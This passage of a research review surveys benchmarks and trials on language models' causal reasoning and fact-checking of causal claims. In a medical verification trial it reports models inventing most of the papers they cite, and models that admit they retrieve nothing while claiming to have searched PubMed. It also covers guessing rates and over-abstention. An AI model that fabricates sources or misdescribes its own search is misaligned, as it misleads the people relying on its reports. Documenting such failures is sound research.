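Correlations like these usually don't establish what causes what. If A and B correlate, but not among cases with the same value of C, three arrangements fit equally well: A could cause C and C cause B, B could cause C and C cause A, or C could cause both. Only 3 of the dataset's 90 three-variable items have the answer "valid", and all three come from the sprinkler pattern.

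The first assumption is strong. Without it, a hidden factor could cause both A and C while B separately caused C, and the same correlations would appear even though A had no effect on C. Family background is such a factor in the paracetamol dispute. By making this assumption, Corr2Cause excludes hidden common causes, the explanation that a fact-checker most needs to consider.

Jin and colleagues tested 17 models, the newest of which was the April 2023 version of GPT-4. About 15 percent of the 1,162 test items were valid. A program that answered "valid" every time would have an F1 of 0.26 on the valid items. GPT-4 scored 0.29, and BART, a small model, scored highest at 0.33.

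Training on more than 200,000 similar items raised the scores greatly, but most of the gain depended on wording. The best trained model, a version of RoBERTa, scored 0.95. Its score fell to 0.55 when Jin and colleagues rephrased the conclusions, and to 0.68 when they kept the original phrasing but renamed A, B and C as Z, Y and X. GPT-2 Large fell from 0.94 to 0.32 after the renaming. Neither change affects the logic, so the models had largely learned what valid items tend to look like.

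### How reasoning models score

Those results come from models that answered immediately. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, do far better. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested two reasoning models on the same items without training them on the dataset.

| Model | F1, one prompt | F1, four prompts |
|---|---|---|
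| Always "valid" | 0.26 | – |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.29 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The four prompts follow a standard statistical procedure, the PC algorithm. The model first works out which variables are directly linked, then looks for the sprinkler pattern, then determines the direction of as many other links as it can, and finally judges the conclusion. o3-mini was almost perfect on the first two steps and made most of its errors on the last two.

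Part of the improvement over GPT-4 may come from the instructions, because even the single prompt named the procedure and listed its steps. The items had also been public for some time, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training. A comparison between two related models is better evidence that the reasoning itself matters. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar gave about 100 items on which Llama 3.3 had made a mistake in the first step to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had built from Llama 3.3. The reasoning model got that step right every time, rechecking the links and correcting itself as it went. Choosing items that Llama had failed exaggerates the gap between the two models, but it doesn't explain a perfect score.

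Published Corr2Cause results appear to stop with these models from early 2025. The nearest substitute for 2026 is CLadder. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) describes it as 10,000 questions that set a formal causal problem inside a short story, with answers calculated by a program. The original questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would score about 50 percent. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports results on newly generated questions of this kind, which no model can have memorised. GPT-5.4 answered 78.8 percent correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 81.4 percent correctly, though GPT-5.5's accuracy ranged from 57 to 97 percent depending on the type of question.

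Models have improved again since then. In one set of results from *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning for agents that analyse data, GPT-6 has a pass rate of 96 percent and GPT-5.5 has 81 percent. The Corr2Cause results describe the models of 2023, so they are not evidence that current models cannot infer causes from correlations.

### Questions about news the models had not seen

A model can answer "what does smoking cause?" without reasoning, because its training text states the answer many times. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much of models' apparent skill is this kind of recall. They collected BBC and Guardian articles published between 1 January and 29 April 2024, after the training cutoffs of all four of their models. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn the articles into multiple-choice questions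 about causes and effects, each with a short background passage. For the harder version, they also used it to make up false cause-effect pairs as wrong options.

| Test | Source of the text | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Before 2011 | 75% | 95% | 99% |
| e-CARE | Before 2020 | 68% | 81% | 86% |
| CausalNet | Written by ChatGPT | 67% | 90% | 93% |
| CausalProbe, easier version | News from 2024 | 62% | 73% | 76% |
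| CausalProbe, harder version | News from 2024 | 57% | 67% | 69% |

Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge from their training and cannot derive it themselves. Scores did drop on the newer text, but the design of the questions clearly matters too. Both versions of CausalProbe come from the same articles, yet Claude scored seven points lower on the harder one. GPT-3.5 and Claude also did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE, which contradicts the paper's claim that scores fall steadily as the text gets newer. And since a language model wrote the news questions, some of the answers marked correct may be wrong, which would lower every score.

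Chi and colleagues also checked whether a model had already seen the test material, by measuring how improbable the least expected words in a text were to the model. The older tests got larger values than the news questions, and they conclude that the news questions are less familiar to the model. But a larger value means that the words were less probable to the model, which if anything suggests that the older tests are less familiar. The publication dates are much better evidence that the news questions are new to the model.

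They also make a theoretical argument that language models predict each word from the words before it, and the order of words in a sentence need not match the order of causes in the world. That is true, but o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also generate their answers one piece at a time, and they solve most Corr2Cause items, which models can't answer by recalling facts about the world. Predicting the next word evidently doesn't prevent a model from working out a causal conclusion.

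In a third version of the test, a question could have several right answers. Chi and colleagues counted a response as correct even if it missed some of them, but not if it included a wrong one. By this measure, GPT-3.5 was right about 75 percent of the time and Claude about 85 percent. The researchers describe false positives as rare, but a fact-checker might disagree, since endorsing a false cause in roughly one question out of six could be too often for their work.

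A test like this also goes out of date. Articles from early 2024 are no longer new to the models of late 2026, so repeating the experiment would require newer ones.

### Misleading data and misleading names

Comparing rates, as ΔP does, guards against being misled by a raw count, but it can still give the wrong answer when the two groups differ in some other way. These invented figures show how.

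| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young patients | 64 of 80 (80%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | −5 points |
| Old patients | 8 of 20 (40%) | 36 of 80 (45%) | −5 points |
| All patients | 72 of 100 (72%) | 53 of 100 (53%) | +19 points |

The drug slightly worsens outcomes for both young and old patients. It looks helpful overall only because doctors gave it mostly to young patients, who tend to recover anyway. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It is a numerical example of a common-cause error, since age affects both who gets the drug and who recovers.

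Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, built a benchmark called CausalPitfalls from Simpson's paradox and 14 similar problems. They generated datasets of more than 500 rows each from causal models they had written, so they knew the right answers. Each problem comes in five versions. In the easiest, they name the confounding factor, tell the language model to adjust for it and ask whether Simpson's paradox is present. In the hardest, they ask only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

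The best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 41 percent of the available marks when it read the raw data and 43 percent when it could write code to analyse the data. Code helped much more on the confounding problems, where o4-mini rose from 41 to 62 percent and GPT-4.1 from 17 to 47. Counting across hundreds of rows without a calculator is hard, so much of GPT-4.1's apparent weakness in causal reasoning was probably due to miscounting. Some of the weaker models did worse with code, often because their code didn't run.

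Scores fell steeply as the questions gave fewer hints. Without code, o4-mini scored 61 percent on the easiest versions and 18 percent on the hardest. Real claims come without hints, so the lower figure is more relevant. It may be somewhat too low, however, because a hidden marking scheme gave credit for steps such as naming the confounder, so a model could lose marks for omitting steps that the hardest question never asked for.

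Du and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they gave three models data on a drink's effect on health and changed only the brand name, which was either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar".

| Brand | What the data showed | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Beneficial | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |
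| HealthPlus | Harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |

GPT-4o and Gemini answered according to the name every time. Claude ignored both the name and the data, calling the drink beneficial in all four cases. Each model was right twice out of four, the same score it would get by always giving one answer. Du and colleagues present this as an illustration, and four cases per model are too few to show more than that. I would still be slow to dismiss it, because relying on names over data matters a great deal in fact-checking, where the names in a claim are nearly always familiar.

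### Agents that choose their own experiments

A fact-checker has to find evidence before weighing it. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, tested how well current models find evidence as agents, which take a series of actions and see the result of each. In the harder part of the benchmark, ACED-Repair, the output of a simulated system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has dropped. The agent can run 15 experiments on about 25 controls before it recommends a fix and explains the cause. The descriptions are realistic, but a program assigned each control's causal role at random, so knowing about greenhouses helps little. The correlations are also often misleading. In some systems, for example, a control improves the reported output but not the real output.

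The table shows how far four of the 12 models got in their first run, as a share of 54 simulated systems.

| What the agent did | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a control that really mattered, on its own | 94% | 91% | 59% | 57% |
| Also tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 54% |
| Ran a fix that worked | 50% | 44% | 39% | 6% |
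| Recommended a fix that worked | 50% | 50% | 39% | 2% |
| Also explained the cause correctly | 41% | 43% | 17% | 2% |

The two GPT-6 models nearly always found a control that mattered, but then missed the right dose or a second control that the fix needed. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed to test the right control at all. Agents that had run a working fix recommended it 95 percent of the time. Single runs are unreliable because results vary between attempts. In three attempts at the same systems, GPT-6.1 Sol met the full standard in 43, 22 and 31 percent of them.

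No model fixed more than 6 percent of the systems in which two independent causes contributed to the loss. Many public claims are about events of that kind, including the Texas flood.

A short script with no language model found a working fix in 51 percent of systems, nearly matching GPT-6 Astra's average of 53 percent over three runs. The script ranks the controls by their correlation with the output, tests them in that order and recommends what works. However, it was poor at explaining the cause, which a fact-check must do to be of much use.

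The benchmark's other part, ACED-Query, includes simple questions that specify which comparison to make. Nine of 17 models scored at least 96 percent on these. But real causal claims, such as the one about 5G in Leicester, seldom include the comparison needed to test them.

### Recall or reasoning

Matej Zečević and colleagues suggested in 2023 that language models are "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements from their training text. Jin also uses the phrase and points out that a test of common knowledge can't rule out such repetition. The rival view is that models do reason about causes but make mistakes when a task is presented in an unfamiliar form.

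*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case that language models can tell causation from coincidence. Methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correctly identified which of two variables causes the other 97 percent of the time, 13 points better than earlier algorithms. But, as Du and colleagues note, the models worked from the names of the variables alone. A model trained on text saying that altitude affects temperature can give the right answer without reasoning, so recall alone could produce a score of 97 percent.

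The brand-name experiment fits the parrot view best, because the models followed their associations with a name instead of the data. The failure of trained models on Corr2Cause after the letters were changed fits a version of that view in which models repeat patterns of wording rather than facts. The drop in performance on fresh news is weaker support, because much else differed between the tests.

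The parrot view is now wrong as a claim about every language model. Corr2Cause uses only letters, the new CLadder questions did not exist when GPT-5.5 was trained, and in ACED-Repair memorized facts are as likely to mislead as to help. A model that could only recite would score near chance on all three. Models may still favor memorized facts when a name is familiar. None of the strong results from 2025 and 2026 tests this more modest claim, because the experiments were designed to make memory useless.

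Good evidence shows that how a task is presented also affects performance. Splitting one prompt into four raised o3-mini's score on Corr2Cause by 18 points. Using code nearly tripled GPT-4.1's score on confounding. In ACED-Repair, agents normally see only the latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the whole history instead, its success rate rose from 41 to 56 percent. A model with no causal reasoning ability would not benefit from these changes. Still, it would be a mistake to blame every failure on an unfamiliar format, because choosing which experiment to run is part of causal reasoning, and an agent that can't do it has a real weakness.

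Models may also be able to reason carefully but not do so unless the prompt calls for it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes an experiment on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models. The researchers presented statistical relationships either with a request to examine them "academically and logically" or as part of a practical task. The models were less cautious in the practical task, but regained their caution when the researchers asked them to reconsider from a causal perspective. One weakness of the experiment is that Claude Opus 4.7 was both the judge and one of the models tested. Still, a fact-checker could apply the finding simply by asking the model outright whether the evidence shows a cause.

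Recall can often settle whether a cause can produce an effect, but deciding whether it did so in a particular case takes reasoning. A model that relies on recall for this may establish only that the cause is possible and fail to examine the case itself. GPT-4's probable bias towards "supports" on CheckWhy may be an example.

### From artificial tasks to real claims

Nobody seems to have measured whether models that do well in these experiments also do well at checking real causal claims. ACED gives some reason to doubt it, because models rank very differently on its two parts, even though the same team built both on the same principle. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored up to 90 percent on ACED-Query's main test, near the top, but almost never repaired a system. GPT-6 Astra repaired the most systems but scored between 41 and 77 percent on ACED-Query, depending on the set-up. If performance on one artificial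 task is such a poor guide to performance on the other, neither is likely to predict much about how well a model checks real claims.

The evidence in the experiments is also far more reliable than a fact-checker's. If a Corr2Cause item states that A is independent of B, the model can take that as true, whereas a fact-checker's evidence may come from a company with an interest in the answer. Most of the tasks concern general patterns, such as whether a drug helps patients, while many public claims are about a single event. A model that handles Simpson's paradox perfectly might help with the paracetamol claim but be no better at judging why a river flooded on a particular morning. ACED-Repair comes closer, since the agent has to explain what went wrong in a particular system, but the agent can rerun that system with different settings, and a fact-checker cannot rerun 4 July 2025 without the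 seeding flight.

Tests on real documents are still rare. *ClimateCause* (2026) uses statements from climate reports. GPT-5.1 was good at telling whether two events in a statement rise and fall together, and did about equally well with and without the original sentence. It was much less reliable at following chains of causes. This is worrying for fact-checking because it is easy to see that two things went up together, but a checker has to examine the causal chain between them.

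## Trials in which language models verify causal claims against sources

In a small trial from August 2026, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues tested eight language models on two fact-checking tasks, finding sources for a verdict and citing them so that readers can look them up (*Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, 2026). The trial used 17 hypotheses of the form "X causes Y", for example that poor circulation in the leg veins causes foot ulcers. The hypotheses came from an earlier analysis of diagnosis codes for diabetic patients who kept returning to the emergency room. Four clinicians had judged 11 of them supported and 6 not.

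Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the peer-reviewed literature contains evidence for the hypothesis. If it answered "yes", it had to name the three strongest papers and give a link, the exact title, the exact abstract and a supporting quotation for each. If it answered "no", it had to explain how it had searched. Two annotators independently checked each response, re-examining it to settle any disagreement, and produced 1,067 annotations.

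| Model | Correct answers (of 17) | Unsupported hypotheses rejected (of 6) | Papers offered | Papers that exist | Exact supporting quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 11 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Mistral | 12 | 1 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen | 12 | 1 | 46 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini Flash | 12 | 1 | 48 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 1 | 48 | 26 | 1 |
| Gemini Pro | 12 | 1 | 48 | 28 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 2 | 45 | 14 | 0 |
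| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 3 | 42 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | unclear | 46 | 17 | 7 |

The eight models' accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.82, while a program that always answered "yes" would score 0.65. Five of the models beat that program by one hypothesis, with an F1 of 0.81 against 0.79. Specificity ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, so each model rejected between one and three of the six unsupported hypotheses.

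With only six unsupported hypotheses, the differences between models mean little. If a model rejects one of six, its true rejection rate could plausibly be from under 1 percent to 64 percent. The general tendency to say "yes" is harder to explain by chance. The models other than GPT-4o accepted every supported hypothesis and rejected unsupported ones in only 10 of 42 judgments, though these judgments covered the same six hypotheses each time.

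GPT-4o was the exception, missing nearly half of the supported hypotheses, but its published figures are inconsistent. Its recall of 0.54 and F1 of 0.64 would fit a set of 13 supported and 4 unsupported hypotheses better than one of 11 and 6. With either set, it answered "yes" nine times, which should have produced at most 27 papers, but the paper lists 46.

### What the prompt asked for

The prompt probably biased the models toward answering "yes". It told them to imagine being a medical researcher "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis", and never asked for evidence against it. A "yes" also meant only that supporting evidence exists, and a false hypothesis can have supporting evidence. For example, several studies found an association between paracetamol and autism, so a model given this prompt could reasonably answer "yes" to the claim that paracetamol causes autism and cite those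 studies.

The clinicians' judgement is an imperfect standard for the same reason. They assessed whether each hypothesis was valid, while the models' answers described what is in the literature, so a model could have found a study that the clinicians did not know about. Ahmed and colleagues do not report whether any of the real papers supported one of the six hypotheses the clinicians rejected.

### Papers that do not exist

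The models cited 369 papers, of which 103 (28 percent) exist. Annotators judged that 67 of the real papers supported the hypothesis and 7 reported only an association. The models gave exact supporting quotations from 9 of the real papers, and 7 of those quotations came from GPT-4o. Only one abstract was accurate.

The accuracy of a model's verdicts had little to do with the quality of its sources. Llama 4 Maverick had the most correct verdicts, but only 1 of the 42 papers it cited both existed and supported its verdict. Its verdicts are therefore very unlikely to have been based on those sources, and a fact-checker who looked up the papers would have had to start the research again.

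The requirement for exact wording is very hard to meet for a model that cannot search, because it has to recite a paper from memory. To find out which models had searched, Ahmed and colleagues asked them. Mistral and DeepSeek-R1 replied that they retrieve no documents. Both contradicted this when explaining a "no": Mistral described a search of PubMed and Google Scholar, and DeepSeek-R1 described one using medical subject headings. "I searched and found nothing" is a common reason for rejecting a causal claim, but it is worthless from a system that never searched, so a checker needs the search log instead of the model's description.

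The models date from 2024 and 2025. A current model with a working search tool would probably invent far fewer papers, so the trial is poor evidence of how often today's systems do so. Search may not affect the tendency to accept unsupported causal claims in the same way. The trial would be easy to repeat.

### Failures of retrieval, search control and judgement

When a system does search, a wrong verdict can arise at several stages. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence through each stage of a system built on a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. Retrieval fetches passages, and search control determines what to look for and whether to search again. The same language model then acts as the judge, reading up to eight passages and giving a verdict. Written rules check that verdict and can change it to "not enough evidence".

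The trial used 293 claims: 100 from AVeriTeC and 193 from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, two datasets of claims written from Wikipedia. The system checked each claim twice, first by searching a small store that held almost nothing but the annotators' evidence, then by searching all of Wikipedia or, for AVeriTeC, a large collection of archived web pages. For the claims with annotated evidence, the table shows where the first fault appeared when the system searched once.

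| First fault | Small stores | Full stores |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing from the store | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence in the store but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Evidence retrieved but not passed to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Judge had the evidence, but the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| All errors | 62 | 90 |

Nearly all the errors with the small stores came after retrieval. With the full stores, most errors occurred because evidence never reached the judge, and accuracy on AVeriTeC fell from 65 to 36 percent. The columns are not strictly comparable because, for AVeriTeC's full stores, the researchers counted evidence as delivered if the judge received any passage from each page the annotators had cited, even the wrong one.

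Better search control did not reverse the loss. The researchers tried a controller that checks whether the evidence is sufficient, one that plans several questions, and an agent that chooses its own searches. The agent reached 42 percent on AVeriTeC's full stores, but it made about 11 model calls per claim instead of one, and the gain could have been due to chance. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it did slightly worse than a single search.

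Another controller comes closest to what checking a causal chain requires, because it uses each answer to form the next question. To check whether the founder of a company was born in France, it finds the founder, then the birthplace, then the country. In the small stores, it scored 14 to 23 points below a single search. Many of its failures were malformed replies from a small model, so the result is weak evidence of how well a stronger model would follow such a chain.

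The judge often did not reach a verdict unless the evidence stated the conclusion outright. Given a passage describing a film as science fiction, it would not refute the claim that the film was horror. Refuting the claim that 5G caused Leicester's lockdown requires a bigger inference, because Full Fact's evidence is that other cities had 5G but no new lockdown. The judge might well abstain on that claim even if given all of Full Fact's evidence.

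The checking rules also caused errors. One rule required extra proof for claims that reported someone's words, which were detected by verbs such as "declared" and "states", so it treated "35% of revenue goes to states" as a report of speech. Seven of the ten verdicts this rule withheld in the small stores had been correct. Together, the rules lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC from 71 to 65 percent, just below the 66 percent that a system would get by always answering "refuted".

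Pavlíček and colleagues do not separate causal claims from other claims. If causal claims were as common in their sample as they usually are in AVeriTeC, the sample would contain only about a dozen, too few to show whether verification fails at a different stage for causal claims than for others.

Other evidence also indicates that retrieval is a serious weakness. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found that replacing retrieved evidence with the annotators' evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. Some of that gain may come from the form of the evidence, because AVeriTeC's annotators could see the claim when they wrote their short answers, and an answer can reveal the verdict.

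### Claims that are false only as a whole

A judge with the right evidence can still approve a claim after checking only its most prominent part. Liu, Rao and colleagues tested this in *When Verification Fails* (April 2026), using what they call compositionally infeasible claims. The evidence supports the main statement in such a claim but contradicts something less prominent, often a relationship between several facts.

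GPT-5-mini generated false claims from true ones about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. It broke the evidence for each true claim into observations, relationships between them, and conclusions. It then altered one relationship or conclusion, kept the observations unchanged, and wrote a false claim from the result. For instance, one trial admitted only Japanese women with a certain type of breast cancer and a tumour larger than 2 centimetres. The false claim gives the disease and tumour size correctly but says that women can enrol regardless of ethnic background. One author checked the 685 generated claims and kept 583.

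The table gives averages over the three kinds of evidence for four of the eight commercial models. "Ordinary" false claims contain a single obvious change, such as a wrong number.

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Compositional false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 93% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 93% | 86% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 83% | 89% | 72% |
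| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 83% | 88% | 70% |

All eight models did worse on the compositional claims with each of the three kinds of evidence. Any one of GPT-5.4's drops is small enough to be due to chance, but chance does not explain drops in all 24 comparisons across the eight models.

The models that caught the most false claims also rejected the most true ones. When the researchers told Gemini to accept a claim only if the evidence explicitly supported every part, it behaved more like Claude, rejecting more false claims and more true ones. Listing the relevant facts for the models did not consistently help, but explaining how the facts fit together did, so the models' main difficulty was combining facts they already had.

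This resembles a missing-link error but is only indirect evidence about such errors. The instructions to GPT-5-mini ruled out causal claims, although the paper's list of errors in the table-based claims includes "occasional causal or categorical overreach". Also, the document supplied in these tests contradicts the false claim, whereas a search on the Texas flood could easily return one page confirming the seeding flight and another confirming the flood, with neither mentioning a link.

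A strict rule would help in that case, because it rejects a claim when nothing supports the causal link. But Liu and colleagues allowed only two verdicts, so the rule would give an unproven causal claim the same verdict as a false one.

These models leaned towards rejecting claims, while those in the medical trial accepted almost everything. The models and subjects differ, but so do the tasks: these models had to decide whether a claim followed from a document, while the medical trial's models had to supply support for a hypothesis. The same model may lean towards rejection in the first task and acceptance in the second.

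### Recent scores on AVeriTeC

The most useful scores for causal claims come from a 2024 competition, described in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They added 1,215 newer claims to the test set, 16 percent of them causal, which brought the number of causal test claims to roughly 315. The scoring again required evidence that resembled the annotators' wording.

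| Claim type | Baseline | Average of the top five systems | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Event or property | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Quotation | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Numerical | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Position of a public figure | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

The best systems did as well on causal claims as on claims about events, and better than on numerical ones, so the 2023 baseline's weakness on causal claims doesn't mean they are inherently harder to score well on. The winner, built on GPT-4o, broke each claim into up to ten questions and searched for an answer to each. This method should suit causal claims, because the decisive evidence is often about something the claim doesn't mention.

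These scores are less impressive for two reasons. First, the organisers found that the evidence supplied for some claims included human fact-checks of the same claims. These would be especially helpful for causal claims, since a fact-check may be the only page that explains why the causal link fails. Second, about two-thirds of the test claims were false, so a system could often be correct by answering "refuted" without examining the causal link.

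Later results do not appear to report causal claims separately. The 2025 competition also changed the rules, so its scores cannot be compared with earlier ones. According to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), entrants had to use open models and check each claim in under a minute, and a new scoring method used a language model to assess the evidence. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reports that the winner scored higher than the organisers' baseline by the new method (0.33 against 0.20) but lower by the old one (0.41 against 0.50).

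Other researchers report the share of correct verdicts on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, without judging the evidence.

| System | Language model | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no evidence | GPT-4o | 53% |
| Always "refuted" | – | 61% |
| ClaimCheck (2025) | Qwen3-4B | 76.4% |
| SkillCheck (October 2026) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.9% |

In *ClaimCheck*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) used a model small enough to run on a home computer and excluded web pages published after the claim. They warn that GPT-4o with OpenAI's search tool, which scored 74.6 percent, had no such cutoff and often found the fact-check that the correct answer came from. Testing a chatbot with such a search tool on old claims will therefore overstate how well it does on new ones.

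*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) describes SkillCheck, a system that gives a model working instructions drawn from the guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse. The instructions raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points over the same system without them. Most of the gain came from using them during the search. On newer claims checked on the open web, accuracy was between 47 and 63 percent, depending on the model.

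An accuracy of 77 percent also does not show how well SkillCheck handles the rarer verdicts. When the researchers gave all four verdicts equal weight, its F1 was at most 50 percent. Always answering "refuted" would score about 19 percent. Systems can also fail on a new subject. In tests by Usmanova and colleagues, the winner of the 2025 competition scored 0.54 on AVeriTeC but zero on social media posts about the climate, for which it had to search 394,000 scientific abstracts.

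None of these systems used the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores are a minimum for what is now possible.

### Withholding a verdict

If a cause is unproven, the right verdict is usually "not enough evidence", which is the verdict the systems have handled worst. The 2024 winner scored 0.73 on refuted claims and 0.12 on claims with too little evidence. Members of the competing teams read a sample of the evidence the systems had retrieved. Where they thought it was insufficient, the systems had answered "refuted" 60 percent of the time and "not enough evidence" 22 percent of the time.

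The scoring encourages this. Among AVeriTeC's development claims, 61 percent are refuted and 7 percent lack enough evidence, so a system that can't decide between those two verdicts will usually score better by answering "refuted". The team Papelo stopped its system from using the two uncertain verdicts because its model predicted them too often, and it came fifth out of 21 teams. A fact-checker who did the same would call some causal claims false when they were only unproven.

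Systems are more likely to withhold a verdict when their evidence is plainly irrelevant. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, the researchers removed the annotated evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, leaving only passages written for other claims. The systems still gave a definite verdict on 7 to 14 percent of the 300 claims. The researchers do not count all of these verdicts as errors, because some may have been correct answers drawn from memory.

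Relevant but inconclusive pages are a harder test. Pavlíček and colleagues' study included 65 Wikipedia claims that annotators had labelled "not enough evidence". The system gave the same verdict on 49 of them when it used the small stores, most of which held nothing on the claim's subject. With all of Wikipedia available, it did so on 14 and gave a definite verdict on nearly all the others. The researchers did not check whether Wikipedia settled some of those claims. Even so, checking a causal claim is much more like the second situation, because a search will normally find plenty about each event.

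A system can also be too cautious. When given the evidence, the smaller of two related models in *Do More Roles* was right on 186 of the 300 claims and the larger on 156, mainly because the larger one abstained far more often. SkillCheck's instructions caused a similar mistake on the claim that 52 percent of Nigerians live in cities. The system found an estimate of 53.5 percent for 2022 and a 2020 speech in which Nigeria's president gave the 52 percent figure. But it required statistics for 2020 itself, so it answered "not enough evidence" when the correct verdict was "supported".

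For the newest models, the available figures come from a factual quiz run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm reports a guessing rate, which is the share of questions not answered correctly where the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 20, has a guessing rate of 50 percent. In October and November 2026, the firm reported rates between 4 and 59 percent for leading models.

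Frequent guessing would be especially harmful when a causal claim is unproven. A guess of "supported" might frighten people away from a safe medicine, and a guess of "refuted" might lead them to believe that researchers had ruled out a risk when nobody had. The wide range suggests that a leading model can avoid guessing often.

But the quiz is only indirect evidence of how models handle causal claims. Each quiz question has a known answer that the model lacks, so declining reflects a gap in the model's information. When a cause is unproven, nobody has the answer. "Not enough evidence" is then the correct response, but giving it reliably requires information about the research, which a model may have. A fact-checking system also has documents to read, and it may wrongly treat two well-documented events as proof of a link between them. A model that avoids guessing at obscure dates could still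 make that mistake.
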